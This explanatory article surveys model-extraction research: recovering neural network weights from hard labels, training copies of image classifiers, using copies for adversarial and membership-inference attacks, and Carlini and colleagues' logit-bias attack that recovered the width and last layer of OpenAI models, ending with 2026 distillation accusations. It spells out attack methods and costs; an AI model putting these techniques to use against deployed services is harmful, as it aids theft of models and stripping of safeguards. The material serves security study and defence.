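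Determining the signs took less than two minutes for each of the four-layer networks. These times exclude collecting the bends, which accounts for nearly all the queries. Each bend took about 265,000 queries, many of them presumably for the 1,568 line searches needed to measure the two normals. Once the bends were collected, recovering a layer took at most 13 million more queries.

Running the attack from start to finish also exposed problems that don't arise when each step starts from exact data. Errors in the early layers accumulate, and some weights have no effect on the bends the attacker has found. This happens to a later unit's weight on an earlier unit when the earlier unit is inactive at every bend found for the later one. Ito and colleagues first look for a new bend where the earlier unit is active. They follow the crease where the decision boundary meets the later unit's activation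 boundary, moving towards the region where the earlier unit switches on. If no such bend exists, they recover the missing weight through the next layer, as they would for an always-active unit.

Bends from a later layer can also pass the grouping test for the current one and lead the attacker to infer a unit that doesn't exist. To catch these errors, the attacker predicts where else the supposed unit's activation boundary would cross the decision boundary and checks for a bend there, which a real unit should produce. Finally, the attacker checks the signs against all the normals collected and flips a sign if doing so makes the recovered weights fit the normals better.

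The attack recovered every unit that was active on more than 1% of random inputs. When each hidden unit's weight vector was scaled to length 1, every recovered vector was less than 0.00001 from the true one. Ito and colleagues suggest that numerical errors and missing units may explain the remaining disagreements. Missing units can't explain the lowest figure, 98.48%, because the attack recovered all 64 hidden units of that network. The copy of the six-layer digit network lacked three units, and the copy of the six-layer clothing network lacked one.

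### How far the result reaches

The four-layer target networks are tiny, with about 13,500 parameters each, almost all of them weights on input pixels. If every distinct setting of 13,500 32-bit parameters behaved differently, the counting bound for ten classes would be about 130,000 queries, so the attack used roughly 40,000 times as many. One reason for the excess is that the attacker can't choose which unit the next bend will belong to, and so finds the units that switch often again and again while waiting for the ones that rarely switch.

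At the 50 cents per 1,000 queries that Google charged in 2016, copying one of the four-layer networks would cost about $2.7 million, and copying one of the six-layer networks about $53 million. At 1,000 queries per second, the larger attack would take more than three years. Since both datasets are public, anyone who wanted a digit classifier of this size could train one for almost nothing. Adding two layers multiplied the number of queries by 20, but two depths aren't enough to establish a growth rate, especially since Ito and colleagues chose how many bends to collect. They say the main thing left to improve is the number of queries it takes to collect bends.

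The agreement figures were measured on standard Gaussian noise, in which every pixel has an independent random value with mean 0 and variance 1. Such an input looks like television static, and about half its values are negative. Agreement on noise doesn't establish agreement on pictures of digits or clothing. If the target assigned most of the noise to one class, even a poor copy could score well.

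The accuracy of the recovered weights is better evidence, and it suggests that the four-layer copies would also do well on real images. This is less certain for the six-layer copies, because Ito and colleagues left out units that were active on at most 1% of noise inputs, and such a unit could still be active for most pictures of a particular digit.

The attack also assumes that the attacker can submit any numbers and that the target computes with high precision. Many image services accept only 256 brightness levels per pixel, so a line search along one pixel ends after eight halvings and locates the boundary only to within about 0.4% of the pixel's range. Yes/no input features, which already rule out line searches on linear classifiers, may also prevent the attacker from following a flat piece of boundary to its next bend.

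### Unknown architectures and convolutional networks

The attacks described so far also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of units in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The attacker guesses the number of units in a layer, starting from one, and runs part of the extraction with each guess. If the guess is too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer each end in one zero per extra unit, so a guess of 20 for a layer of 16 units produces four zeros. The method worked in experiments on a range of deep networks, but it needs raw outputs.

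According to Shen and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker who sees only hard labels could infer the layers' widths by counting the groups of bends in the decision boundary. The attacker could then stop adding layers once every bend belonged to a unit already recovered. Shen and colleagues describe this as theoretical analysis that no experiment on a deep network had yet confirmed.

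Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. They often include max pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each small window. Max pooling adds a new kind of bend to the decision boundary, which can occur where the output at a different position in the window becomes the largest.

The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced the faster grouping also extends the hard-label attack to convolutional networks. Every position uses the same kernel, so the attack can recover the kernel by combining bends from different positions instead of waiting for several bends at one position. On LeNet-5, a small classifier with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, the attack recovered both convolutional layers in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. This is fewer queries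 than the four-layer networks above needed, but the attack left out the fully connected layers and assumed that the architecture was known.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, remove the second of these restrictions. A unit in a convolutional layer receives only a small patch of the layer's input, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. If the non-zero weights fill a 5 × 5 patch, the kernel is 5 × 5, and the distance between the patches of neighbouring units shows how far the kernel moves at each step. Similar patterns reveal the pooling and the number of kernels. The method works with logits or hard labels, because both attacks produce the same weight vectors at this stage. Liu and colleagues recovered the convolutional architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries. An attacker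 still needs the other methods for the fully connected layers that follow.

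## How is a large classifier copied when its weights cannot be solved for?

Recovering the weights of a network with about 13,500 parameters from hard labels took more than five billion queries. ResNet-34, an image classifier that researchers often target, has over 20 million parameters. To copy a model of that size, attackers train another network to give the same answers rather than try to recover the original's weights.

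They collect inputs, send them to the target, and use its answers as labels for training the copy. If the target gives an input the label y, the copy's loss on that input is

loss = −ln(probability the copy gives to y)

The loss is 0.11 if the copy gives the target's label a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if the probability is 10%. Training adjusts the copy's weights to lower the average loss. The copy can have a different architecture from the target, and its weights need not resemble the target's. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it also works on language models.

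Choosing the inputs is the difficult part. An attacker would like in-distribution data, meaning inputs that resemble those in the target's training set, but may have little or none.

### Varying a few real images

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, tested a method that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker starts with 100 real images, ten from each class, gets hard labels for them, and trains a first copy. They then make a new version of each image by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the copy's loss:

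x' = x + λ × sign(gradient of the copy's loss at x)

Suppose the copy's score for "yes" is 2x₁ − x₂ and the target answered "yes" at (1, 1). The loss rises if x₁ falls or x₂ rises, so with a step size of λ = 0.1 the next query is (0.9, 1.1). The attacker can compute this without querying the target. As in the adaptive retraining of linear models, the new queries move towards the copy's boundary. Each round doubles the number of labelled images, so ten rounds turn 100 into 102,400.

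Moshruba and Parsa compared this with three other ways of making new images. The targets were small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photos in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Every attack had the same 102,400 queries, and the table gives each copy's fidelity on real test images:

| How the attacker alters the images | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
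|---|---|---|---|
| One step that raises the copy's loss (Papernot) | 96.1% | 77.5% | 24.4% |
| Five much smaller steps of the same kind | 87.0% | 78.7% | 22.6% |
| Steps towards a randomly chosen other class | 98.4% | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| Random shifts in brightness or colour | 83.4% | 72.8% | 30.7% |

The choice of method made a large difference on the digits, but every method failed on CIFAR-10. The random colour shifts, which don't use the copy's boundary, did best there. Photos vary far more than digits, and altered versions of 100 photos apparently cover too little of that variety.

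The Papernot copy for CIFAR-10 agreed with its target on 65% of random-noise images but only 24% of real photos. An attacker who tested it on noise would have badly overestimated how often it agreed on real photos.

Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, also look for inputs near decision boundaries, but they start without any real images. They search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters a set of candidates and keeps the best ones. On three image datasets, they report making more accurate copies than existing attacks with 10 to 600 times fewer queries.

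### Inventing the inputs

In a data-free attack, the attacker has no real images and trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into images. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, train two copies and reward the generator for images on which the copies disagree. If the copies label an image differently, at least one must differ from the target, so the target's answer will correct it. This applies the version-space idea, using two candidates to represent the whole set.

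The attacker measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the copies' probabilities. If one copy gives "cat" 90% and the other gives it 10%, the standard deviation is 0.4. If they give it 60% and 50%, the standard deviation is 0.05. The generator earns a second reward for covering all the classes equally. The attacker can calculate both rewards without querying the target, and sends it only the finished images.

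Earlier data-free attacks used a generator to find images on which a single copy and the target disagreed. Improving an image required knowing how the target's output would respond to small changes in it. The attacker had to estimate this from the target's confidence scores for many slightly altered images, which took many queries.

With 10 million hard-label queries, Nguyen and colleagues' copy reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the target's 95.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the copy reached 56.4% and the target 77.3%. Most of the improvement came early, and on CIFAR-10 the copy reached 75% after about two million queries.

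An attacker without real images also has no test set, so they can't tell when to stop. In one run of an older attack called DisGUIDE, the copy had 51.4% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. The accuracy swings because the generator keeps changing the kind of image the copy trains on. Nguyen and colleagues steady the accuracy by keeping a base generator. In each round, they adapt a temporary version of it, then move the base only part of the way towards that version.

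Results for data-free attacks depend heavily on the set-up. When Nguyen and colleagues reran DFME, a well-known attack from 2021, it reached 59.1% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) lists it at 88.1% with 20 million. One possible reason for the gap is that Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the target's data to match the range of the generator's images, because a real attacker would rarely know that range.

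### Borrowing or generating realistic photos

The simplest approach is to send the classifier photos of things unrelated to its task. Correia-Silva and colleagues did this in 2018 with an attack called Copycat CNN, and Orekondy and colleagues followed in 2019 with Knockoff Nets. Sanyal and colleagues report a comparison in which the target had 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and returned confidence scores. The Knockoff copy reached 65.7% with photos from 40 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100, and 46.6% with photos from only ten.

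If the borrowed images are very different from the target's own, the copy can be much worse. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, describes an attack on a medical-image classifier that was 85.7% accurate. The attacker sent it everyday photos or medical images of another kind. The copies were 35% to 40% accurate, and hard labels worked slightly better than confidence scores.

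Borrowed photos can also guide a generator. Sanyal and colleagues trained one to produce images that a second network couldn't distinguish from a reference set. Their attack used eight million hard-label queries. When the reference set was drawings of random triangles, rectangles and ellipses, the copy reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Photos from the 40 CIFAR-100 classes raised this to 92.1%, close to the target's 95.6%. But photos of house numbers and of celebrities' faces each gave about 85%, hardly better than the drawings.

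An attacker can now generate suitable images instead of collecting them. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion, a commercially available image generator, with "a photo of a" followed by each class name. They trained the copy first on these images with the class names as labels, then on some of the same images with the target's hard labels. For a CIFAR-10 target with 93.9% accuracy, the copy reached 81.5% after 5,000 queries and 87.9% after 200,000.

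The copy was already 80.6% accurate before the first query, which accounts for most of the accuracy in those results and should be kept in mind when comparing them with the much lower data-free results. Using 5,000 of the target's answers added less than one percentage point, and using 200,000 added about seven. On CIFAR-100, the target contributed more, raising accuracy from 45.5% to 60.5% after 150,000 queries.

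### The target as a labelling service

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that the attacker's data generally matters more than how cleverly they choose queries, and that the practical threat from extraction is "often exaggerated". It also criticizes published attacks for varying the data and the method at the same time, so that nobody can tell which produced a good result.

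To separate the two, they first consider an attacker with no method, who sends the target a random part of its training data and trains a copy on the answers. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 10% of the training data got a copy with 79.2% accuracy, and one with 50% got 92.1%, compared with the target's 95.5%. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the copies reached 77.9% and 81.9%, compared with the target's 83.6%.

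The attacker could then add other queries, such as random images, photos from other datasets, or images generated by DFME. These improved the copy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half the data.

A comparison of attacks on CIFAR-10 also suggests that realistic images save a great many queries:

| Inputs | Answers | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
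|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training photos | Confidence scores | About 5,000 | 95.5% | 79.2% |
| Real training photos | Confidence scores | About 25,000 | 95.5% | 92.1% |
| Images from Stable Diffusion | Hard labels | 200,000 | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Generator guided by CIFAR-100 photos | Hard labels | 8 million | 95.6% | 92.1% |
| Generator guided by drawn shapes | Hard labels | 8 million | 95.6% | 84.5% |
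| Generator without any images | Hard labels | 10 million | 95.6% | 85.2% |

To test how much the target's answers help an attacker, Shafran and colleagues also trained copies on the same real images with three kinds of label: the target's confidence scores, its hard labels, and the true labels from the dataset. All three copies reached nearly the same accuracy and learned at about the same speed. The target was acting as a labelling oracle, and a person could have supplied the same information by looking at the photos.

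The information measure from the login-page and credit-score examples helps to explain this. Someone who recognises the object in a photo can predict a 95.5%-accurate target's answer 95.5% of the time. Even if the target's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine other classes, the answer has an entropy of only about 0.4 bits. An attacker who can't recognise the object may get up to log2(10), or 3.3 bits, but most of that information is about the photo, and any competent labeller could supply it.

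Confidence scores made no difference here, although they cut the number of queries for a logistic regression model by a factor of fifty. In that attack, the attacker turned each score into an exact equation and solved for the weights. Someone training a large network on ordinary photos doesn't use the scores that way. Scores did help attackers who had little real data and sent unrealistic queries. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data plus random images, the copy reached 47.2% with scores and 26.4% with hard labels. With 10% of the data, the gap was only 1.3 percentage points.

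### A target with a false boundary

An answer about an unrealistic input helps the attacker only if the target treats realistic inputs in a related way. A linear classifier always does, because the same straight boundary runs through the whole input space. Shafran and colleagues imagine a boundary that is a straight line through the origin in the region with real inputs, but follows other lines outside it. One number describes that line. With one extra line on each side, the attacker has to find five numbers, and with two on each side, nine. Only the first number affects real inputs, but an attacker who doesn't know where the real inputs are has to learn every number.

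They built a hybrid target to test this on real classifiers. For each query, the hybrid calculates what the original model's confidence would be if its logits were halved, which lowers the confidence. With two classes, for instance, 98% becomes 88%. If the result is above a threshold, the hybrid returns the original model's answer. Otherwise it returns a false one. It finds the nearest of several reference points, five for each class, and returns scores typical of a different class assigned to that point. Inputs near the same reference point therefore get similar false answers, and the attacker can't easily recognise them as false.

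With this target, queries outside the training distribution helped the attacker much less. The attacker's accuracy fell towards what sending only the real data would have achieved, and sometimes below it. The effect was weaker on MNLI, where both the nonsense queries made of real words and the sentences from Wikipedia share much of their vocabulary with the real inputs.

The false boundary also affected ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

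| Confidence threshold | Real test images that got false answers | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% |

At the higher thresholds, some of the attacker's losses may come from copying a worse model. Shafran and colleagues present the hybrid as a way to measure what unrealistic queries contribute, not as a finished defence.

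The experiment shows what would happen if a target's answers to unfamiliar inputs were unrelated to its task. It doesn't show that they are unrelated in ordinary models, and the success of data-free attacks suggests they aren't. Shafran and colleagues also estimate that a random image has only a 0.00001% chance of being in-distribution for the CIFAR-10 target. They treat an image as in-distribution if the target is at least 90% confident after its logits are halved. Without the halving, 59% of random images passed the same test, so the estimate depends more on how they measure familiarity than on the images.

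### Is copying cheaper than training?

For an attacker who only wants an accurate model, the alternative to extraction is training one from scratch. Shafran and colleagues compare the costs for CIFAR-10. At Amazon's price of 4 cents per label, labelling all 60,000 images costs $2,400, and they assume the images themselves are free. A DFME attacker sends 20 million queries, so extraction is cheaper only if

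20,000,000 × price per query < $2,400

which means a price below $0.00012. An attacker who sends 3,000 real images and nothing else would break even at 80 cents per query.

Data-free extraction of a CIFAR-10 classifier is poor value, even with the newer method. At Google's 2016 price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, 20 million queries would cost $10,000, about four times as much as the labels. The 10 million queries in Nguyen and colleagues' attack would cost $5,000, and the copy would still be about ten percentage points less accurate than the target.

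The case against using a target to label real images is weaker. The attacker with 3,000 images could have them labelled at Amazon's price for $120, so querying the target saves money only if it charges less than 4 cents per query, not 80 cents. At Google's 2016 price, the 3,000 queries would cost $1.50. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that extraction can save on labels in fields such as medicine, where labelling takes expertise. If a specialist charged $5 per image, labelling 60,000 images would cost $300,000, and even 20 million queries would cost less than that at any price below 1.5 cents each.

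In the Stable Diffusion results, the copy owed most of its accuracy to realistic images, as Shafran and colleagues would predict. But the results weaken their assumption that an attacker must either obtain in-distribution data or send a very large number of queries, because an image generator now offers a cheap substitute for that data when the classes are everyday objects. At the 2016 price, Shi and colleagues' 200,000 queries would cost $100, not counting image generation. This approach is less promising for a classifier of rare medical conditions, which a general image generator may not depict correctly.

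Other researchers consider the choice of queries more important. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) states that the efficiency of training a copy depends heavily on the query strategy, and Biton Dor and Mirsky's savings support this. Moshruba and Parsa's results suggest that both sides can be right. The strategy mattered for digits, where 100 examples already gave a copy with 72% fidelity, but it couldn't make up for missing data on photos.

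Shafran and colleagues limit their argument to attackers who want accuracy, leaving out attacks that aim for an exact copy. An attacker who wants to reproduce the target's mistakes can't replace its answers with true labels, because only the target's answers show which photos it gets wrong.

### What an imperfect copy is good for

A copy can be much less accurate than its target and still help with other attacks. One such attack uses adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Finding an effective alteration is much easier with a model's gradients, which an attacker can compute for the copy but usually not for the target. If the two boundaries are similar, an alteration that fools the copy will often fool the target too, which researchers call transfer.

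Moshruba and Parsa measured transfer from their copies, allowing fairly large changes to each pixel. The Papernot copy of the clothing classifier had 77.5% fidelity, and 84% of the images altered using it changed the target's answer. The CIFAR-10 copy had only 24.4% fidelity, yet the figure was still 44%, although changes this large might alter some answers whatever their direction.

Making the target give a particular wrong answer is harder, because the copy has to match the boundary between the correct class and the chosen wrong one. The Papernot copy of the digit classifier achieved this for only 11% of images. The copy trained by moving images towards randomly chosen classes achieved it for 50%, although its fidelity on ordinary digits was only about two percentage points higher. Fidelity on real images can therefore be a poor measure of how well a copy's boundary matches the target's.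 Biton Dor and Mirsky also found that sampling near the boundary raised transfer from 60% to 82% on average.

Copies can also reduce the number of queries needed to recover training data. Model inversion repeatedly adjusts an image until a face-recognition model labels it as a particular person with high confidence, and through an API every adjustment takes a new set of queries. Tramèr and colleagues ran the inversion on a copy and needed 41,216 queries instead of about 800,000.

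A copy also helps with membership inference, which tests whether someone's record was in the training set. When a service returns only hard labels, an attacker can run this test by measuring how far the record is from the decision boundary, because an overfitted model treats its training records differently from new ones. According to *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), an earlier attack of this kind needs about 10,000 queries per person. *LoMime* instead trains a copy on hard labels and measures the distances on the copy.

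They tried this on records of places people had visited, their purchases, and hospital stays in Texas:

| Dataset | Queries | Copy's fidelity | Correct inferences using the copy | Correct inferences using the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 10,000 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 88.7% |
| Locations | 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Purchases | 100,000 | 72.7% | 68.0% | 84.9% |
| Purchases | 1 million | 96.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
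| Hospital stays | 1 million | 88.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |

The location copy let the attacker identify training records almost as well as the target did, even though it disagreed with the target on nearly 9% of inputs. The conditions favoured the attacker. Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted the targets, which were almost perfect on their training data but only 54% to 66% accurate on new records. The attacker also started with about a tenth as many auxiliary records as there were records in the training set.

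The direct attack takes 10,000 queries per person, so the 100,000-query location copy takes as many queries as attacking ten people directly, and the million-query copies take as many as attacking a hundred. Once a copy is trained, the attacker can check any number of people on their own computer without querying the service about them.

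## What do a language model's answers give away?

A language model produces text by classifying repeatedly. It has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step, it takes the text so far, computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities with softmax, and selects one token. It then adds this token to the text and repeats the process. Each token in an answer is therefore a hard label from a classifier with very many classes.

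Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. If each token in the vocabulary is treated as a class, one token of an answer can reveal up to log2(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. Most tokens reveal much less because the attacker can guess them.

Many services also choose each token at random according to its probability, instead of always choosing the most likely one. An attacker can estimate these probabilities by repeating a question and counting how often each answer appears. With a thousand repetitions, the attacker can estimate a probability of 30% to within about three percentage points, but can learn almost nothing about a token with a probability of one in a billion, because it almost certainly won't appear.

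The attacks that recover a ReLU network's weights don't work on language models. These attacks rely on tiny changes to the input, and a token can't change by a tiny amount. Language models are also far larger than the networks those attacks have recovered, and they use other activation functions and extra components such as attention, which lets the computation for one token draw on earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the other end of the network, with the last layer.

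### Why the last layer shows through

Just before it computes the logits, the model represents the text so far as a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The last layer has h weights for each token, and the token's logit is the sum of the numbers in the hidden state, each multiplied by its corresponding weight. The model's width, h, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, the width ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

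Suppose a toy model has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b. The logits are a for "yes", b for "no" and a + b for "maybe". An attacker who doesn't know this sends three prompts and sees the logits (2, 1, 3), (0, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 7). The third list is twice the first plus the second. Any further answer will also be a combination of the first two, because all the answers lie in one plane. A plane has two dimensions, so the model's width, the number of values in its hidden state, is 2.

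With a real model, the attacker collects more lists of logits than the width and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors push every list slightly out of the subspace, so Carlini and colleagues compute singular values, which measure how far the lists extend in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. They tried this on six open models whose widths they could check, and the result was exact or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

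The same lists reveal the last layer itself, up to a linear transformation. In the toy example, the attacker can write the first two answers side by side and read off two weights per token:

| Token | True weights | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| no | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| maybe | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The recovered weights differ from the true ones, but the weights for "maybe" are still the sum of those for "yes" and "no". The same rule turns every true pair (u, v) into the recovered pair (2u + v, v). Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker can determine the true weights exactly from the logits, because the earlier layers could undo any such change and leave every logit the same. This ambiguity resembles the one that comes from rescaling a hidden unit in a ReLU network, but it is much larger. For a model with a width of 1,024, the unknown transformation contains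 about a million numbers.

The width alone was worth knowing, since it tends to go with the total number of parameters, and companies had stopped publishing either.

### How a top token gives up a number

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. But it let users set a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the service adds to a chosen token's logit before applying softmax. Developers use it to steer a model towards or away from certain words. Users could bias up to 300 tokens at once.

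An attacker can use a large bias to push four unlikely tokens into the top five, next to the model's usual favourite. Softmax shifts all the log probabilities by the same amount, so the differences between them survive. If y_R is the favourite's log probability, y_i is that of a pushed token and B is the bias, the gap between their original logits is

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

(The paper prints a minus sign before B.) Each query reveals four logits relative to that of the most likely token, so the attacker covers the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

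A much stricter API would still leak token probabilities. Carlini and colleagues consider one that returns only the top token's log probability and allows no logit bias except −1. Lowering a token's logit by 1 makes every other token slightly more likely, and the increase is larger if the lowered token was more likely to begin with. If the top token's probability rises from 60% to 64%, the lowered token must have had a probability of about 10%, even though it never appeared in an answer.

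The attack also works when the API returns only the top token, without probabilities. Suppose the model answers "yes" and the attacker wants to know how much lower the logit for "maybe" is. They repeat the prompt with a bias added to that logit. The answer switches to "maybe" once the bias exceeds the gap between the two logits, so from each answer the attacker learns whether the gap is smaller than the bias they chose.

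Repeated halving then finds the gap, as it found the credit-score cut-off. If the gap is 3 and the attacker knows only that it is below 100, a bias of 50 gives "maybe", and so do 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125. A bias of 1.5625 gives "yes". Ten queries locate the gap to within a range of 0.1, and twenty to within a range of 0.0001, even though the service never sends a number.

Finding the gaps one token at a time took about ten queries per logit. Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 3.7, with higher precision, by biasing many tokens in the same query. The returned token must have the highest biased logit, so each answer gives an inequality for every other token in the query. The counting bound limits an answer to about 8.2 bits when 300 tokens are biased, and specifying a logit between −100 and 0 at the precision they reached takes about 24.6 bits. If all values in that range were equally likely,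 no method could average fewer than three queries per logit.

The attack took one query for every four logits when the top five log probabilities were available, and about 15 times as many queries when they were hidden.

### What it cost to measure OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024, after getting the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
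|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage. After they aligned their version with the true one, the typical error per weight was below 0.001. The attacks took millions of queries (up to 40 million to find the width of a GPT-3.5 model), but each query was only a few tokens long.

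Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack. Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, before the paper came out. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log probabilities it returned, which blocked the cheapest versions of the attack. The version that needs only the top token remained possible on any service that still accepted a logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently.

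The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layer before it, because everything earlier in the model is non-linear. But theirs was the first attack to extract precise information about the parameters of a deployed language model of this type. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does. In 2026, the companies complained about distillation.

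### Copying what a model does

An attacker can distil a language model by collecting its answers to many prompts and training another model to produce the same tokens. The training uses the same loss as copying an image classifier, applied to each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 labels. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

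Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this to its model Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What they targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
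| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

The laboratories did not reconstruct Claude this way. Suppose each of the 16 million answers had 1,000 tokens and each token yielded the full 16.6 bits, for a total of about 270 billion bits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, contains 4 trillion bits, about 15 times as many. The comparison is rough, since many settings of the parameters behave alike, but it also overstates what the attacker learns, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. The laboratories also sent prompts about tasks they cared about, rather than trying to find Claude's decision boundaries everywhere. Their models' behavior on other tasks comes from the rest of their training.

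DeepSeek didn't always want its models to behave like Claude. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use such grades as the reward when training a model by trial and error. In the terms used for classifiers, the goal is accuracy on chosen tasks, and fidelity to Claude matters only where it improves that accuracy.

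Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with, for example, biological weapons. Losing those safeguards would be another failure of fidelity, though the copier may not mind.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three laboratories "with high confidence", based on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and that details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This evidence about who sent the queries is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it without the logs.

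In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time. It attributes the extraction attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any. It says it observed no direct attacks on its models by the government-backed groups it tracks.

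The US government made the strongest accusations. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

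Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 could have contributed to a later update, but not to the original R1.

Some campaigns have also tried to obtain the reasoning that a model generates before its answer, which companies withhold or only summarise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes one such campaign. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot AI but says it is unclear whether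 a single actor was behind all of the activity.

The 16,000 requests are a thousandth of what Anthropic reported, but OpenAI counted requests that matched one pattern over two days, while Anthropic added up whole campaigns. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many requests succeeded, which models they targeted, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, adds that the company offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

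Tom's Hardware also describes a September report in which Anthropic accuses Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If this is right, the requests would also have been useful for copying Claude. Someone copying an image classifier often has no in-distribution data, but a company that forwards its own customers' questions gets answers to exactly the kind of input its model will face.

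### How much did distillation contribute?

The dispute peaked over Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make K3. The advisory later repeated the accusation.

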